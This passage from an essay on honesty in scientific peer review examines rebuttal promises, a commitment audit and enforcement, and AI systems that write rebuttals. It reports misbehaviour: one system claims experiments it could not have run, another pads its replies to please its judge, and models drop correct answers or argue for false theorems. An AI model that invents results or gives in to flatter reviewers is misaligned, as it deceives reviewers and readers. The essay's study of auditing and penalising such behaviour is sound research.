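A video is only a modest test of understanding, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote and nobody asks hard questions. A job interview is harder to prepare for. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. When only three recent papers count, one bad paper is a third of the recent evidence, so candidates would have a good reason to read their own papers closely and little reason to publish more than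 three.

These measures suit theory, where most of the evidence is in the paper and somebody who understands a proof can usually tell whether it is correct. They would help less with the flood paper, whose author could explain the method perfectly in a video, answer every question at an interview, and still have invented the ten runs.

### Signing for work one doesn't understand

Researchers disagree about whether a person should sign for an AI's argument without being able to follow it. In *Who is responsible for knowledge created with AI?*, Kozminski University's account of a 2026 debate, Anna Morgan-Thomas of the University of Glasgow argues that authors should not put their names to a claim that AI helped to shape unless they can explain, justify, reconstruct and revise it. Morgan-Thomas prefers this standard to a ban on AI, which would be hard to enforce, and to disclosure alone, which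 could become an empty ritual.

By that standard, Levy's statistician could not sign for the clinical part of the trial if an AI had helped to write it. Nor could a mathematician sign for a Lean-checked proof that is too long or too strange to follow, even though the proof is certainly valid. A more workable rule would separate promising that a proof is correct from promising to answer reviewers' questions about it. The first promise can rest on Lean and a careful reading of the formal statement, but the second requires understanding the proof. Someone who doesn't understand it can only pass each question to the AI and send back its reply, so the reviewer learns nothing from having a person in between.

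Such a person may still have a reason to check the AI's replies, because their own name is at risk, but that reason weakens as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a professor has a continuation value of 38 and a false statement is detected with probability 0.3. Signing a false statement then carries an expected loss of 11.4. If one in five of the AI's statements is false, signing one unchecked carries an expected loss of about 2.3. If one in twenty is false, the expected loss is about 0.6. If checking a statement takes effort worth 1, the professor will check in the first case but not in the second. The professor stops checking once fewer than about one statement in eleven is false.

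Even that assumes colleagues would punish the professor as severely for signing carelessly as for lying. If they punished carelessness half as severely, the professor would stop checking once the share of false statements fell to about one in six. A human guarantor is therefore most likely to catch an unreliable AI's errors, and may let a better AI's remaining errors through.

Guarantors will also check more if checking takes less effort. The professor doesn't need to understand the flood model to judge the sentence about the ten random starts. The computer that trained the model keeps a record of each run, and counting the runs and reading off the results might take ten minutes. A guarantor with access to the records is therefore much better placed than the reviewer to check experimental claims, and can honestly vouch for a result without being an expert in the method.

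## Promises made in rebuttals and whether they are kept

A guarantor can count the training runs an author reports, but not the ones the author has only promised. *Commitment Checklist* (Chen and Gurevych, 2026) compared the rebuttals of thousands of papers with the final versions to find out how often authors keep such promises.

### Comparing rebuttals with final papers

The papers came from ICLR 2025 and the 2024 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). For each paper, Chen and Gurevych gave a language model the author's replies and the reviewers' comments. The model copied, word for word, every passage in which the author promised to add, revise, clarify or release something, and matched it to the criticism it answered.

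They then gave a model the commitment, the criticism and the final paper, and asked whether the paper contained the promised change and where. The answer had to be yes or no, so an author who promised ten runs and reported seven could be marked either way. Finally, a model sorted the unfulfilled commitments by type.

| | ICLR 2025 | EMNLP 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 7,192 | 1,050 |
| Commitments | 84,739 | 4,320 |
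| Average per paper | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| Most in one paper | 59 | 21 |
| Fulfilled | 75.89% | 72.91% |
| Share of unfulfilled: experiments or comparisons | 28.1% | 31.5% |
| Share of unfulfilled: discussion or limitations | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| Share of unfulfilled: code or data | 4.8% | 2.9% |

On average, ICLR papers leave nearly three commitments unfulfilled and EMNLP papers about one. At both conferences, authors most often fail to deliver promised experiments, but they also promise experiments more often than anything else. Chen and Gurevych don't give a fulfilment rate for each type of promise, so authors may be no more likely to break a promise to run an experiment than a promise to correct a typo.

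### How far to trust the figures

To test the method, Chen and Gurevych had native English speakers label 600 of the commitments, recruiting them through Prolific, a website where researchers hire study participants. Human evaluators rated only 72.86% of the resulting reference answers as correct, and three language models rated between 74% and 78% as correct. Some of the disagreement may come from asking people without specialist training to read machine learning papers, and whether a paper has "clarified" something is also partly a matter of opinion.

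If these figures mean that about a quarter of the checks are wrong, the error rate is about as large as the share of promises the audit reported as broken. Suppose authors kept every promise and the model wrongly marked a quarter of them as broken. The audit would then report 75% fulfilled, almost exactly what it found. If instead all the errors came from the model counting any vaguely relevant sentence as fulfilment, authors would have broken nearly half their promises.

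Chen and Gurevych think that 75% accuracy is enough to spare most authors excessive false alarms. Whether it is depends on how many promises authors break. If they broke one in ten, and the model was right 75% of the time about kept and broken promises alike, a paper with twelve commitments would get three or four warnings, about three quarters of them false. Authors could tolerate that error rate in a reminder, but it would be far too high for a penalty.

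The audit also counts some statements that are not promises. Its instructions to the model list "We have added…" as an example, as well as "We push this to future work", which says that the author will not do something. Since ICLR authors could revise their papers during the discussion, many of the 84,739 commitments may describe changes they had already made. If half did, and the model found 90% of those changes in the final paper, the rate for promises about future changes would be 62%.

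Chen and Gurevych also don't explain what they compared a rebuttal with when an ICLR paper had no camera-ready version. ICLR accepted 3,704 papers in 2025, so at least 3,488 of the 7,192 in the audit, nearly half, never had one. (The EMNLP sample contains only accepted papers.) If Chen and Gurevych used the last draft on OpenReview, they will have counted some promises as broken because the conference rejected the paper.

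The audit is good evidence that authors make many promises and don't keep all of them, but the true share of unkept promises could be well above or below a quarter.

An author whose paper is rejected can still make the promised changes before submitting it elsewhere. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) looks at 25 ICLR review histories in which reviewers had raised ethical concerns. Authors often replied at length, and their replies included partial concessions that were missing from resubmissions. New reviewers who haven't seen the old rebuttal can't ask about the missing concessions.

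### Why promises go unkept

Suppose three authors each promise ten runs in a rebuttal, and none of their final papers includes them. Ana never meant to do the runs. Ben meant to, but ran out of computer time. Chloe did all ten, saw the method fail in six, and left all ten out. Anyone comparing the rebuttals with the papers would find the same gap in each. Only Ana lied in the rebuttal, but Chloe may have done readers the most harm, because she hid evidence against the method.

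Chen and Gurevych stress that a broken promise does not prove bad faith. Authors trying to satisfy a reviewer may be too optimistic, and the time between acceptance and the final deadline is often very short. If a promised experiment fails, Chen and Gurevych think the author should report the failure, perhaps in an appendix, because the reviewer may have raised a score because of the promise.

Lack of time only partly excuses a broken promise at ICLR 2025. According to ICLR's calendar, authors learned the decisions on 22 January and had until 14 March to submit the final text, which is about seven weeks, or fifteen from the end of the discussion. Ben could easily train a small flood model ten times in seven weeks, but an author whose model takes a month to train could not. An author who expects a rejection also has little reason to start the promised work before the decision. Lack of space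 is an even weaker excuse, because ICLR let authors put appendices in the same file as the final paper.

Neither excuse works well for promises that take an afternoon to keep, such as uploading existing code or adding a paragraph on the method's weaknesses. Chen and Gurevych attribute many of these omissions to neglect, but suggest that some authors leave out the weaknesses to avoid drawing attention to them. *Position* (2026), a paper on making machine learning research easier to verify, notes that reviewers sometimes give credit for a promise of code. It adds that it is easy to find conference papers whose code pages have read "code coming soon" for more than a year.

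Authors seem to promise much less when acceptance doesn't depend on it. The Unjournal publishes evaluations of research without accepting or rejecting it. The Unjournal's *Do authors update their papers after Unjournal evaluations?* (2026) tracks 57 evaluations. Only seven authors said they intended to update their work, and five papers showed clear and substantial changes in response to the evaluations. The comparison with ICLR is loose, because some of these authors may have regarded their papers as finished.

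### Whether publicity helps

ICLR makes its review discussions public, while EMNLP keeps them private. If fear of exposure made authors keep their promises, the fulfilment rate should be higher at ICLR, and it is, but only by three percentage points.

The comparison can't show how much publicity matters, because the conferences differ in too many other ways. ICLR authors could keep some of their promises during the discussion, which would raise their rate, while the rejected papers in the sample could lower it. ICLR authors also made almost three times as many commitments per paper, perhaps including more small and easy ones. Their papers averaged 28 pages, against 18 at EMNLP, so a model could more easily miss a promised change. The checks are wrong perhaps a quarter of the time, and a small difference in how they go wrong at the two conferences could produce a gap of three points or hide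 a much larger one.

Publishing rebuttals may also lead authors to promise less and keep more of their promises, if they expect strangers to read the rebuttal. But it will make no difference if they think hardly anyone will compare the rebuttal with the final paper.

A comparison within one conference would be more informative. ICML began publishing the reviews and author responses of accepted papers in 2025, and it did not allow revised papers during the discussion before or after that change. If its organisers gave researchers access to the private responses from 2024, the researchers could use the same method to compare accepted papers from the two years. Even then, other things could have changed between the years, such as how many authors used AI to write their responses.

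### Promises on record that nobody enforces

Researchers also make promises in their published papers, where everyone can see them. Many journals require a statement on whether other people can have the data. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak examined the articles that 333 open-access journals published in January 2019. They found 1,792 whose authors had indicated that they would share their data, and wrote to all of them to ask for it. 93% refused or never replied, and 6.8% supplied the data. Authors who had made no such statement were just as likely to share, so readers could not use the statement to predict who would.

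Complaining to the journal doesn't necessarily help. In *Promised Data Unavailable?*, Nuijten describes a clinical study whose authors had promised to put their data in a university repository and lift the restrictions after a year. For nine months, they ignored repeated requests for the data. The journal, *JAMA Psychiatry*, replied that it encouraged data sharing but did not require it, and could not make the authors agree to the request. Nuijten points out that it could at least have published a correction saying the data were unavailable.

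Medical researchers make a more precise promise when they register a trial. They state in advance which outcomes they will measure, so that they can't pick the most flattering ones afterwards. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 against the plans their authors had registered or published. In 58 of them, the authors had dropped, added or switched outcomes without saying so. The study counted openly declared changes as correct reporting, so a sentence of explanation would have been enough.

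Goldacre and colleagues then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published only 23 of the letters, although they had endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare such changes. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours.

Showing reviewers the registered plan may not be enough for them to catch these changes. In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, Jones, Adams and colleagues report an experiment at 13 medical journals. In one phase, reviewers received a sheet listing each trial's registered outcomes. The main outcome in the published paper matched a clearly registered one in 40% of cases with the sheet and 38% without it. The comparison covers only 173 published papers, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

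### Giving authors a reason to keep their promises

Chen and Gurevych propose a checklist for authors to complete before they submit the final version. Software would list each commitment word for word, with a tentative verdict on whether it was kept. In one of their examples, an author promised to test a system on a dataset called MovieCoref, and the software reports that the name does not appear in the final paper. The author must then say where the work is, explain why it is missing, or report that the software made a mistake. Optionally, the conference could also run the check itself and give its organisers a summary. At EMNLP, finding and checking the promises cost about $0.03 per paper, or roughly $30 for all 1,050.

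A checklist should help authors who forget, and it would force Chloe either to mention her failed runs or to lie about them. It would do little to stop an author who trained the model four times and reports ten results, because the software only checks that the table is there. Chen and Gurevych also acknowledge that authors might make fewer explicit promises, or vaguer ones, in response. They don't want the checklist to punish authors, which is sensible given how often the software may be wrong, but this means authors who deliberately break promises have little to fear.

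Some conferences penalize authors who break their promises. The *Camera-Ready Paper Instructions* for the 2026 meeting of AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, require authors who promised to release code or data to do so by the final deadline. If they don't, the conference may exclude the paper. Other conferences make acceptance conditional on agreed changes, as editors at the journal TMLR can. TMA, a conference on measuring internet traffic, gives authors a shepherd, a reviewer who oversees the revision. Authors send the shepherd a plan and a timetable, and need the shepherd's approval before submitting the final version.

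Conditional acceptance works because the conference can still withdraw the acceptance if the author breaks the promise. Suppose acceptance is worth 10 to the flood paper's author, and avoiding the work of the promised runs is worth 1. After an ordinary acceptance, the author already has the 10, and doing the runs only adds work. Under conditional acceptance, skipping the runs risks the 10 to save 1, so the runs are worth doing if the chance of a check is above one in ten. This should work even on a student who is about to leave research, because the penalty falls on the current paper and doesn't depend on future trust.

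Reviewers can also insist on seeing the changes before they decide. CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, invites revised versions of promising papers. In 2026 it received 6,730 submissions, and its committees discussed 2,565 revised papers and conditionally accepted 1,705. Under this system, authors have much less need to promise changes, but reviewers have to assess many papers twice.

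None of these rules removes the temptation to make up good results, because an author who must deliver ten runs to get a paper published still wants all ten to succeed. *Assessing the effects of a precommitment policy applied during peer review* (Haber, Errington and colleagues, 2024) proposes a policy that deals with this, called Registered Revisions. When reviewers ask for new data or analysis, the author writes a plan for the work. If the editor approves it, the journal agrees to publish the paper as long as the author carries out the plan, whatever the results.

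Under Registered Revisions, the flood paper's author would propose training from ten random starts and reporting all ten results. Once the editor had approved this, the author would get the same publication whether the method won six times out of ten or every time. Most safeguards are meant to increase the author's expected loss from lying, but Registered Revisions reduces *g*, the gain in the honesty condition. Some gain remains, because a method that always wins will attract more citations, and a lazy author could still invent the runs. The journal also has to be willing to publish a disappointing result, which it may not be if the paper's only claim is that the method works better.

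There is little evidence yet on whether the policy works. *The Registered Revisions Project*, from the Center for Open Science, describes a pilot at seven journals that randomly assigned eligible papers to Registered Revisions or ordinary review. By 31 May 2025, the pilot had randomised 24 papers, and only five had reached a final decision. The project mainly measures how long papers take to reach a decision. It also records how often authors report null results, which may be a better measure of honesty, since authors with less reason to hide failures should report more of them.

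### A commitment log for an AI author

Human authors make promises partly because they can't finish the work during the discussion. An AI author may be able to start at once, and ICLR's discussion lasts about two weeks, long enough to train the flood model several more times. The AI's operator could therefore allow it to promise only what it can't finish before the decision. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) describes a system for human authors with a similar rule. If an answer needs new experiments, the system produces a to-do list instead of results.

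The operator can also log every statement its AI makes to reviewers. If the AI told one reviewer that it had trained the model ten times and another that it had time for only four, software could find the contradiction before the decision. A log would also make it easier to apply the criteria Kong and colleagues recommend for judging AI rebuttal systems, which include whether evidence supports their claims, whether readers can trace the revisions, and whether authors fulfil their commitments.

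Suppose the AI author has trained the flood model from four random starts and beaten the standard method in two. An entry in its log might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "The method won in two of four random starts. We will add six more to the camera-ready version, whatever they show." |
| Evidence | The computer's records of the four runs, and the seeds (the numbers that fix each random start) for the other six |
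| Deadline | The day the camera-ready version is due |
| Check | Software confirms that the records contain ten finished runs with the right seeds, and compares the results with the final table |
| Consequence | If a run is missing or a result differs without an explanation, the conference excludes the paper and adds the failure to the model version's error record |

Naming the seeds in advance stops the AI from training the model thirty times and reporting the best six. Naming the check in advance also avoids much of the disagreement in Chen and Gurevych's audit, because people are far more likely to agree on whether a record contains ten runs than on whether a paper has clarified something. The same applies to human promises. In Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* (2026), David Moher of the University of Toronto, who co-wrote a paper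 on how weakly journals enforce data sharing, says that monitoring probably helps most when the language is unambiguous.

The AI author must not be able to edit the log or write the training records. The conference could keep a copy of the log, or a hash of it, so that the operator couldn't quietly change an entry later. *Position* proposes that authors attach training logs to their submissions for reviewers to verify. In a more demanding version, authors would also submit the model's predictions and the program that scores them. An operator could still forge the records, but forging ten consistent ones takes more work than writing one false sentence and would be much harder to pass off as a mistake.

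A good log would supply shared memory and attribution, two of the conditions for reputation to work. In the earlier example, an author lost trust after only 51% of lies. If the log made attribution and memory certain, that would rise to 80%, the detection rate. But an AI author may lose nothing when people expose its false statements, and then the higher rate wouldn't deter it. Most of the researchers in Gabelica and colleagues' study didn't share their data, even though they had promised to in print under their own names.

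The penalty in the log's last row therefore works only if a conference applies it and it matters to somebody. Developers could use the results of the checks in training, so that they affect what the AI writes. Losing one paper may not matter much to an operator with hundreds of others, so the conference could penalise a poor overall record instead. An operator with 200 papers under review and twelve commitments in each would have 2,400 promises outstanding, enough to measure how often a model version's promises are kept. If the rate fell below, say, 95%, the conference could tell reviewers to give that version's promises no credit when they score its papers. All 200 papers would then get credit only for work finished before the decision.

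## When the wish to persuade makes rebuttals less honest

Checking commitments works because a broken promise leaves evidence. When nobody can check a statement, readers judge its author partly by how the statement sounds, so an author who wants a good reputation may do better by saying something false, even if they would rather tell the truth.

### An honest adviser who avoids looking biased

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who has imperfect information about which of two decisions is right. Some advisers want the same outcome as the person they advise, while others always push for one particular decision. After the decision, the truth becomes known, and the adviser then gives advice on a new question. One of Morris's examples is a journal editor who suspects that a referee is biased in favour of a paper.

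Suppose the editor thinks that half of all such referees are biased and always recommend acceptance, and that the other half are honest and judge a paper correctly three times out of four. If a referee recommends a paper that turns out to be good, the editor's confidence that the referee is honest falls from 50% to 43%, because an honest referee had a 75% chance of recommending it and a biased one was certain to. If the paper turns out to be bad, that confidence falls to 20%. Biased referees never advise rejection, so even a mistaken rejection raises the editor's confidence to 100%.

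An honest referee who likes the paper therefore has a reason to advise against it. The referee in this model only wants good papers to get in, but has to be believed next time to help with that. If future advice matters enough, honest referees advise against more papers to protect their reputations, which makes a recommendation look even more suspicious, and biased referees then stop recommending papers too. The advice is then worthless because it has nothing to do with the paper.

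Authors can face the same problem. Suppose a reviewer of the flood paper says rainfall records from before 1970 are unreliable and asks the author to drop them. The author has worked with the records for years and knows they are sound, but can't prove it in a short reply. Because stubborn authors reject every criticism, the author may worry that refusing will look stubborn and drop the records just to seem reasonable, which makes the paper worse.

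According to Morris, the benefits of reputation can outweigh its harm. Reputation also makes biased advisers give less biased advice and helps people learn which advisers are biased. All information is certain to be lost only when the current decision matters little compared with later ones. Reputation can also support honesty if advisers can prove afterwards what they knew. That is another reason to keep training records, although no record could capture the author's feel for old rainfall data.

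### An expert who avoids the right repair

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) gives an example in which an expert's concern for looking good destroys the whole value of the expert's service. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) explains the example, in which the expert is a car mechanic. Each car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one replaces every engine. Motorists can see which repairs earlier customers' cars got, but not whether those cars needed them.

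Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist and the wrong one is worth −2. A visit to an honest mechanic is worth 1, and a visit to a bad one is worth −0.5 on average, so motorists will come if they are more than one-third confident that the mechanic is honest. They start at 90%. Each engine replacement halves the odds that the mechanic is honest, because an honest mechanic replaces the engine in only half the cars. After four replacements in a row, motorists' confidence is down to 36%. A fifth would lower it to 22%, and motorists would stop coming.

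An honest mechanic who has just replaced four engines therefore has a strong reason to give the fifth car a tune-up, whatever it needs. Motorists can work this out, and they stay away after the fourth replacement because a mechanic who gives every car a tune-up is no more useful to them than one who replaces every engine. The mechanic then has the same reason to avoid the fourth replacement, and the same logic applies to each earlier one, back to the first customer, so a patient, honest mechanic ends up with almost nothing.

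Ely and colleagues find the same effect wherever customers can stay away and anything that would attract them might also be mistaken for the work of a bad expert. Reviewers can stay away by ignoring rebuttals. An author who makes up results can always report ten new runs within days. If reviewers know this, an honest author who has just finished ten real runs may prefer to leave them out. An AI author that could do the runs overnight would look even more suspicious.

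Letting motorists learn later whether the repairs worked solves the mechanic's problem only if that information is perfectly accurate. Letting them forget old repairs doesn't help much either. Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, finds that if motorists see only recent repairs, a long memory still ruins the mechanic, while a short one teaches them too little to affect their decisions. But the result fails if enough mechanics are honest whatever the consequences, and Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when customers also have long-run aims. Peer review probably meets both conditions to some extent, since many authors are honest by nature and reviewers come back year after year.

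Evidence from car garages is mixed on whether reputation keeps experts honest. In *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, Schneider (2012) sent undercover customers to garages with a test car, sometimes posing as one-off visitors and sometimes as people who might return. Unnecessary repairs and missed faults were both common, and the prospect of repeat business made no significant difference. In California's vehicle emission tests, repeat business did matter, but it rewarded firms for passing cars. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* reports that customers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Similarly, authors will return to a company that sells rebuttal-writing software if their scores went up, and they may not ask why.

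### Giving in to reviewers and fighting critics

Frey (2003) argues in *Publishing as Prostitution?* that authors get papers into journals only by slavishly following anonymous referees' demands. Frey defines intellectual prostitution as "acting against one's convictions in order to get a reward". In Frey's account, a lucky author waits about a year and then receives an invitation to resubmit on terms that two or three referees have spelled out. Most scholars can't refuse, because their careers depend on publications. Frey proposes that the editor decide whether a paper is worth publishing and that the author be free to ignore the referees' suggestions.

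This is an argument, not a measurement, and referees are often right when authors are convinced the referees are wrong. But a survey gives some idea of how often authors give in to one demand that has little to do with quality. Wilhite and Fong (2012), in *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing*, asked researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business about editors who tell authors to cite more papers from the editor's own journal without saying what the paper lacks. About one in five of the 6,672 who replied had experienced this. More than half said they would add superfluous citations before submitting to a journal known for it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so the one in five could be too high.

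Authors behave quite differently once the paper is out. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues wrote to journals about 58 misreported trials and analysed how the trials' authors responded. The authors often contradicted the reporting guidelines, for instance by arguing that they could choose outcomes after a trial had started. Some made incorrect statements about their own papers. Others attacked the critics personally, or said that readers should trust the people who had run the trial. Some authors probably misunderstood the rules and meant what they wrote, and the analysis doesn't show how common each response would be among authors in general.

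So authors may protect their publication by conceding too much to a reviewer who can reject the paper and too little to a critic who can't.

Many authors also seem to overestimate how much admitting an error would hurt their reputation. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) gave 281 published scientists scenarios in which another group failed to reproduce a finding. The scientists expected this to harm a researcher's reputation more than it actually did among their colleagues, and they thought better of a researcher who admitted being wrong than of one who didn't. The cases were hypothetical, but the results fit the mild treatment of authors who report their own errors. An author who overestimates the harm may hide an error that it would have been better to admit.

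Confessing can backfire. Macdonald once accepted an automated invitation to referee Macdonald's own paper and called it "the best paper ever written". Nobody noticed, but when Macdonald confessed, the editor rejected the paper at once. An editor might well be kinder about an honest mistake than about a prank.

### Software that learns to persuade

Several research groups have built systems that write rebuttals. *Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026) describes one called RebuttalAgent. It first profiles the reviewer by labelling their stance, attitude, main concern and apparent expertise, then classifies the criticism. Next it plans a strategy and writes a reply, using extracts from the paper under review.

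The developers first trained a small language model on about 70,000 examples that stronger models had written, starting from real reviews and replies. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out several replies and becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. Most of the score came from the model's own ratings:

- 30% for its analysis of the reviewer and its strategy;
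- 30% for the reply's persuasiveness, clarity and correct use of evidence;
- 30% for avoiding stock phrases;
- 10% for using the right format, which a simple program checked.

None of these ratings is a separate score for truth. The instructions for the third rating tell the model to ignore technical correctness. They also suggest a high mark for a reply like "We have now corrected this number throughout the manuscript", even though the system can't edit the manuscript.

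He and colleagues knew that the model might make up data, so they removed criticisms that called for new experiments from its training examples. This doesn't seem to have been enough. In one of their examples, a reviewer asks how the authors chose a mathematical space and whether the choice affects performance. RebuttalAgent replies that "we have conducted additional experiments", reports that one sampling method led to slightly faster convergence, and directs the reviewer to "Section X.Y". The system cannot run experiments, so this claim has the same problem as the sentence about the ten random starts. The developers present the reply as an improvement on the untrained model's and offer the claim as an example of rigour.

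People can also give high scores to persuasive replies that contain invented claims. Three researchers rated replies to 100 criticisms for persuasiveness and gave RebuttalAgent 9.34 out of 10, compared with 9.04 for OpenAI's much larger o3 model. They had no experimental records to check the replies against. The ranking depends on the judge. A scoring model that the developers had trained gave RebuttalAgent 9.42 and o3 9.21, but GPT-5 gave RebuttalAgent 7.83 and o3 8.64.

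In *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that splits a review into separate points and finds the relevant paragraphs of the paper. A language model that hasn't seen the paper then suggests several defences, and a planner picks the one the paper best supports. The planner is the only part they train, and it learns from human rebuttals that had raised review scores.

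Each defence either claims that the reviewer has misunderstood something or argues that the criticism doesn't undermine the paper. When a reviewer complained that a method for hiding images did much worse than a rival called HiNet, the system suggested arguing that the reviewer's measure was unsuitable, that the method was better than HiNet in one setting, and that it worked well on a harder task. The system had no option to say that the reviewer was right. Han and colleagues left out admissions of weakness because language models already make them by default, and left out promises of new experiments because a model could use them to avoid answering.

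The researchers report results above the average human level. GPT-4o compared the system's replies with the real authors' and chose the system's 51% to 76% of the time, depending on the underlying model. A second judge, which the researchers had trained to predict reviewers' scores, gave the human rebuttals 5.72 and two of the system's four versions slightly less. Three human experts checked some of GPT-4o's choices, but only choices between two versions of the system, so no person compared the system with human authors. Neither automated judge could check whether a statement about an experiment was true, so a human author who had run one would have got no extra credit for it.

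*Paper2Rebuttal* takes more precautions. Its system turns requests for new experiments into to-do lists, can write "[TBD]" in a draft wherever a result is missing, and checks that the authors don't make conflicting promises to different reviewers. This stops the software from inventing the ten runs, though the author can still type in a false number. When Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the replies and judged them on relevance, argument and tone, the system raised the average mark from 3.85 to 4.23 out of 5, but the mark for supporting evidence rose by only 0.09. Removing the checks raised the mark for covering the reviewer's points from 4.51 to 4.54. The developers found that the unchecked model was padding its replies to appease reviewers. The difference is tiny, but it suggests that a system trained on this judge's marks could learn to pad.

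Of the four systems, only *Defend* (Khatri and Patwardhan, 2026) scores factual correctness separately. The tool drafts a reply to each point, and an author who dislikes a draft can correct the tool's assessment of whether the criticism is sound and how to respond. Khatri and Patwardhan tested this process on 185 passages from reviews of four papers, using human-checked labels instead of corrections from a live author.

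| Score out of 1 | One-step rebuttal | Step by step, software's own labels | Step by step, human-checked labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Refuting criticisms where the authors had | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.76 |

A language model did the scoring and treated the real authors' rebuttals as correct. If an author had invented ten runs, a reply that repeated the claim would have counted as true. The labels also came partly from those rebuttals, so they gave the software some information about what the authors had said. Still, the large gap in refutation suggests that the model's main difficulty was identifying when to disagree. On its own, it scored only 0.53 at judging whether a reviewer's criticism was flawed, probably little better than guessing.

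### Models that give in and models that argue

Tests outside peer review have found the same tendency to give in. For *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged their answers. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, usually for the better, but in about 15% of cases they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Challenges that cited a source were the most likely to cause these errors, which is worrying because peer reviewers often cite sources.

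Whether a model accepts a challenge depends partly on how the challenge is presented. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) found that models were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user made it in reply to them than when they saw both arguments side by side. Detailed reasoning made a challenge more persuasive even if its conclusion was wrong. Before the AI author answers a reviewer, an operator could therefore show the objection and the paper's claim to a fresh copy of the model without assigning it a side.

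Models can also resist changing their answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), Kumaran and colleagues let models answer a question, gave them advice, and let them answer again. Models that could see their first answer became more confident in it and changed it less often, yet they also gave opposing advice more weight than they should have. Models will sometimes argue for false claims when asked, too. *BrokenMath* (2025) gave models false theorems to prove, and GPT-5, the best of those tested, went along with the falsehood 29% of the time. All these models are well behind today's best, so the 29% figure is probably out of date.

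A person who defends a published paper usually has years of work and a reputation to protect. A model that gives in to criticism has no such stake, and may just have learned that people like agreement. Training it to win arguments would stop it from giving in, but wouldn't make it better at judging who is right.

How useful an author's concessions are to a reviewer depends on how much more often the author concedes to sound criticisms than to mistaken ones. Suppose half of a reviewer's criticisms are sound, and consider three authors with made-up concession rates.

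| Author | Concedes if the criticism is sound | Concedes if it is mistaken | Chance it is sound after a concession | Chance it is sound after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive person | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |
| Model that gives in easily | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Model trained to argue | 2% | 2% | 50% | 50% |

When a defensive person concedes, the reviewer can be fairly sure that the criticism was sound, but a refusal is very weak evidence that it was mistaken. With a model that gives in easily, a refusal is more informative than a concession. The reviewer learns nothing from a model trained to argue, however good its replies sound. A reviewer who doesn't know which kind of author wrote a rebuttal can't interpret a concession. An operator could find out which kind its AI is by sending it a few hundred criticisms that experts have already judged, some sound and some mistaken,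 and could then publish how often it concedes to each.

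## Audits and penalties in the training of AI authors

If tests show that an AI author invents experimental runs, its developer can retrain it with reinforcement learning that penalises every false statement an audit catches.

### How a training penalty differs from a career penalty

Suppose a model in training writes eight replies to the reviewer who asked whether the flood result was luck, and three of them report ten successful runs that never took place. If the developer scores those three below the other five, the training software adjusts the model's weights to make such replies slightly less likely. After many rounds, the model may hardly ever write one.

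A human author who worries about their career holds back because they foresee the loss, but training can change a model's behaviour without the model foreseeing anything. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, which applies the economics of crime to language models. They call a model "incentivized" to do something if training makes the behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

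A training penalty can therefore work on an author with no future. A conversation that will end in ten minutes runs on the weights that training produced, as does a version the operator will retire next month. The penalty's effect doesn't depend on whether either has future payoffs at stake or how much it values them.

The threat of punishment can deter a person from a lie they have never been punished for, but a training penalty affects only the false statements that a model makes in training and an audit catches, plus any behavior similar enough for the change to carry over. If a model invents results only after a reviewer has asked three times, and reviewers in training never ask more than once, the penalties may not affect that behavior.

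Developers could also tell a model about the penalties, which might deter it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which sanctions backed by conclusive proof reduced crime among most of the agents. In one study, the main offender received 54 of the 57 sanctions and did not change its behavior. That agent had been prompted into this behavior, and all the agents used the same model, so the result may not apply to models that lie for other reasons.

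### Errors found after training

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. If another group fails to reproduce the flood result two years later, a lower score for the old rebuttal changes nothing unless the operator trains the model further or trains a successor. A human author may still be in research by then and can suffer for the failed replication, but the model version that wrote the rebuttal may no longer be in use.

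Evidence that arrives late can still improve later versions of the AI. The operator would need to keep the reviewer's question, the material the AI had when it answered, and its reply. When the new evidence arrives, the operator puts the old question to the version now in training and scores its replies against what people have since learned. The new version is being trained on a question that nobody could score before, rather than penalized for its predecessor's lie.

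The operator has to be careful about what counts as an error. Suppose the AI truthfully reported ten successful runs, and the other group failed to replicate them because it used different rainfall data. If the operator lowers the score of truthful replies, the next version may learn to be vague about its results. A failed replication is a good reason to check the original training records, but the operator should treat the claim of ten successful runs as false only if the records contradict it.

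### How often to audit and how heavily to fine

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the expected punishment. For a fine, that is

expected fine = probability of detection × severity.

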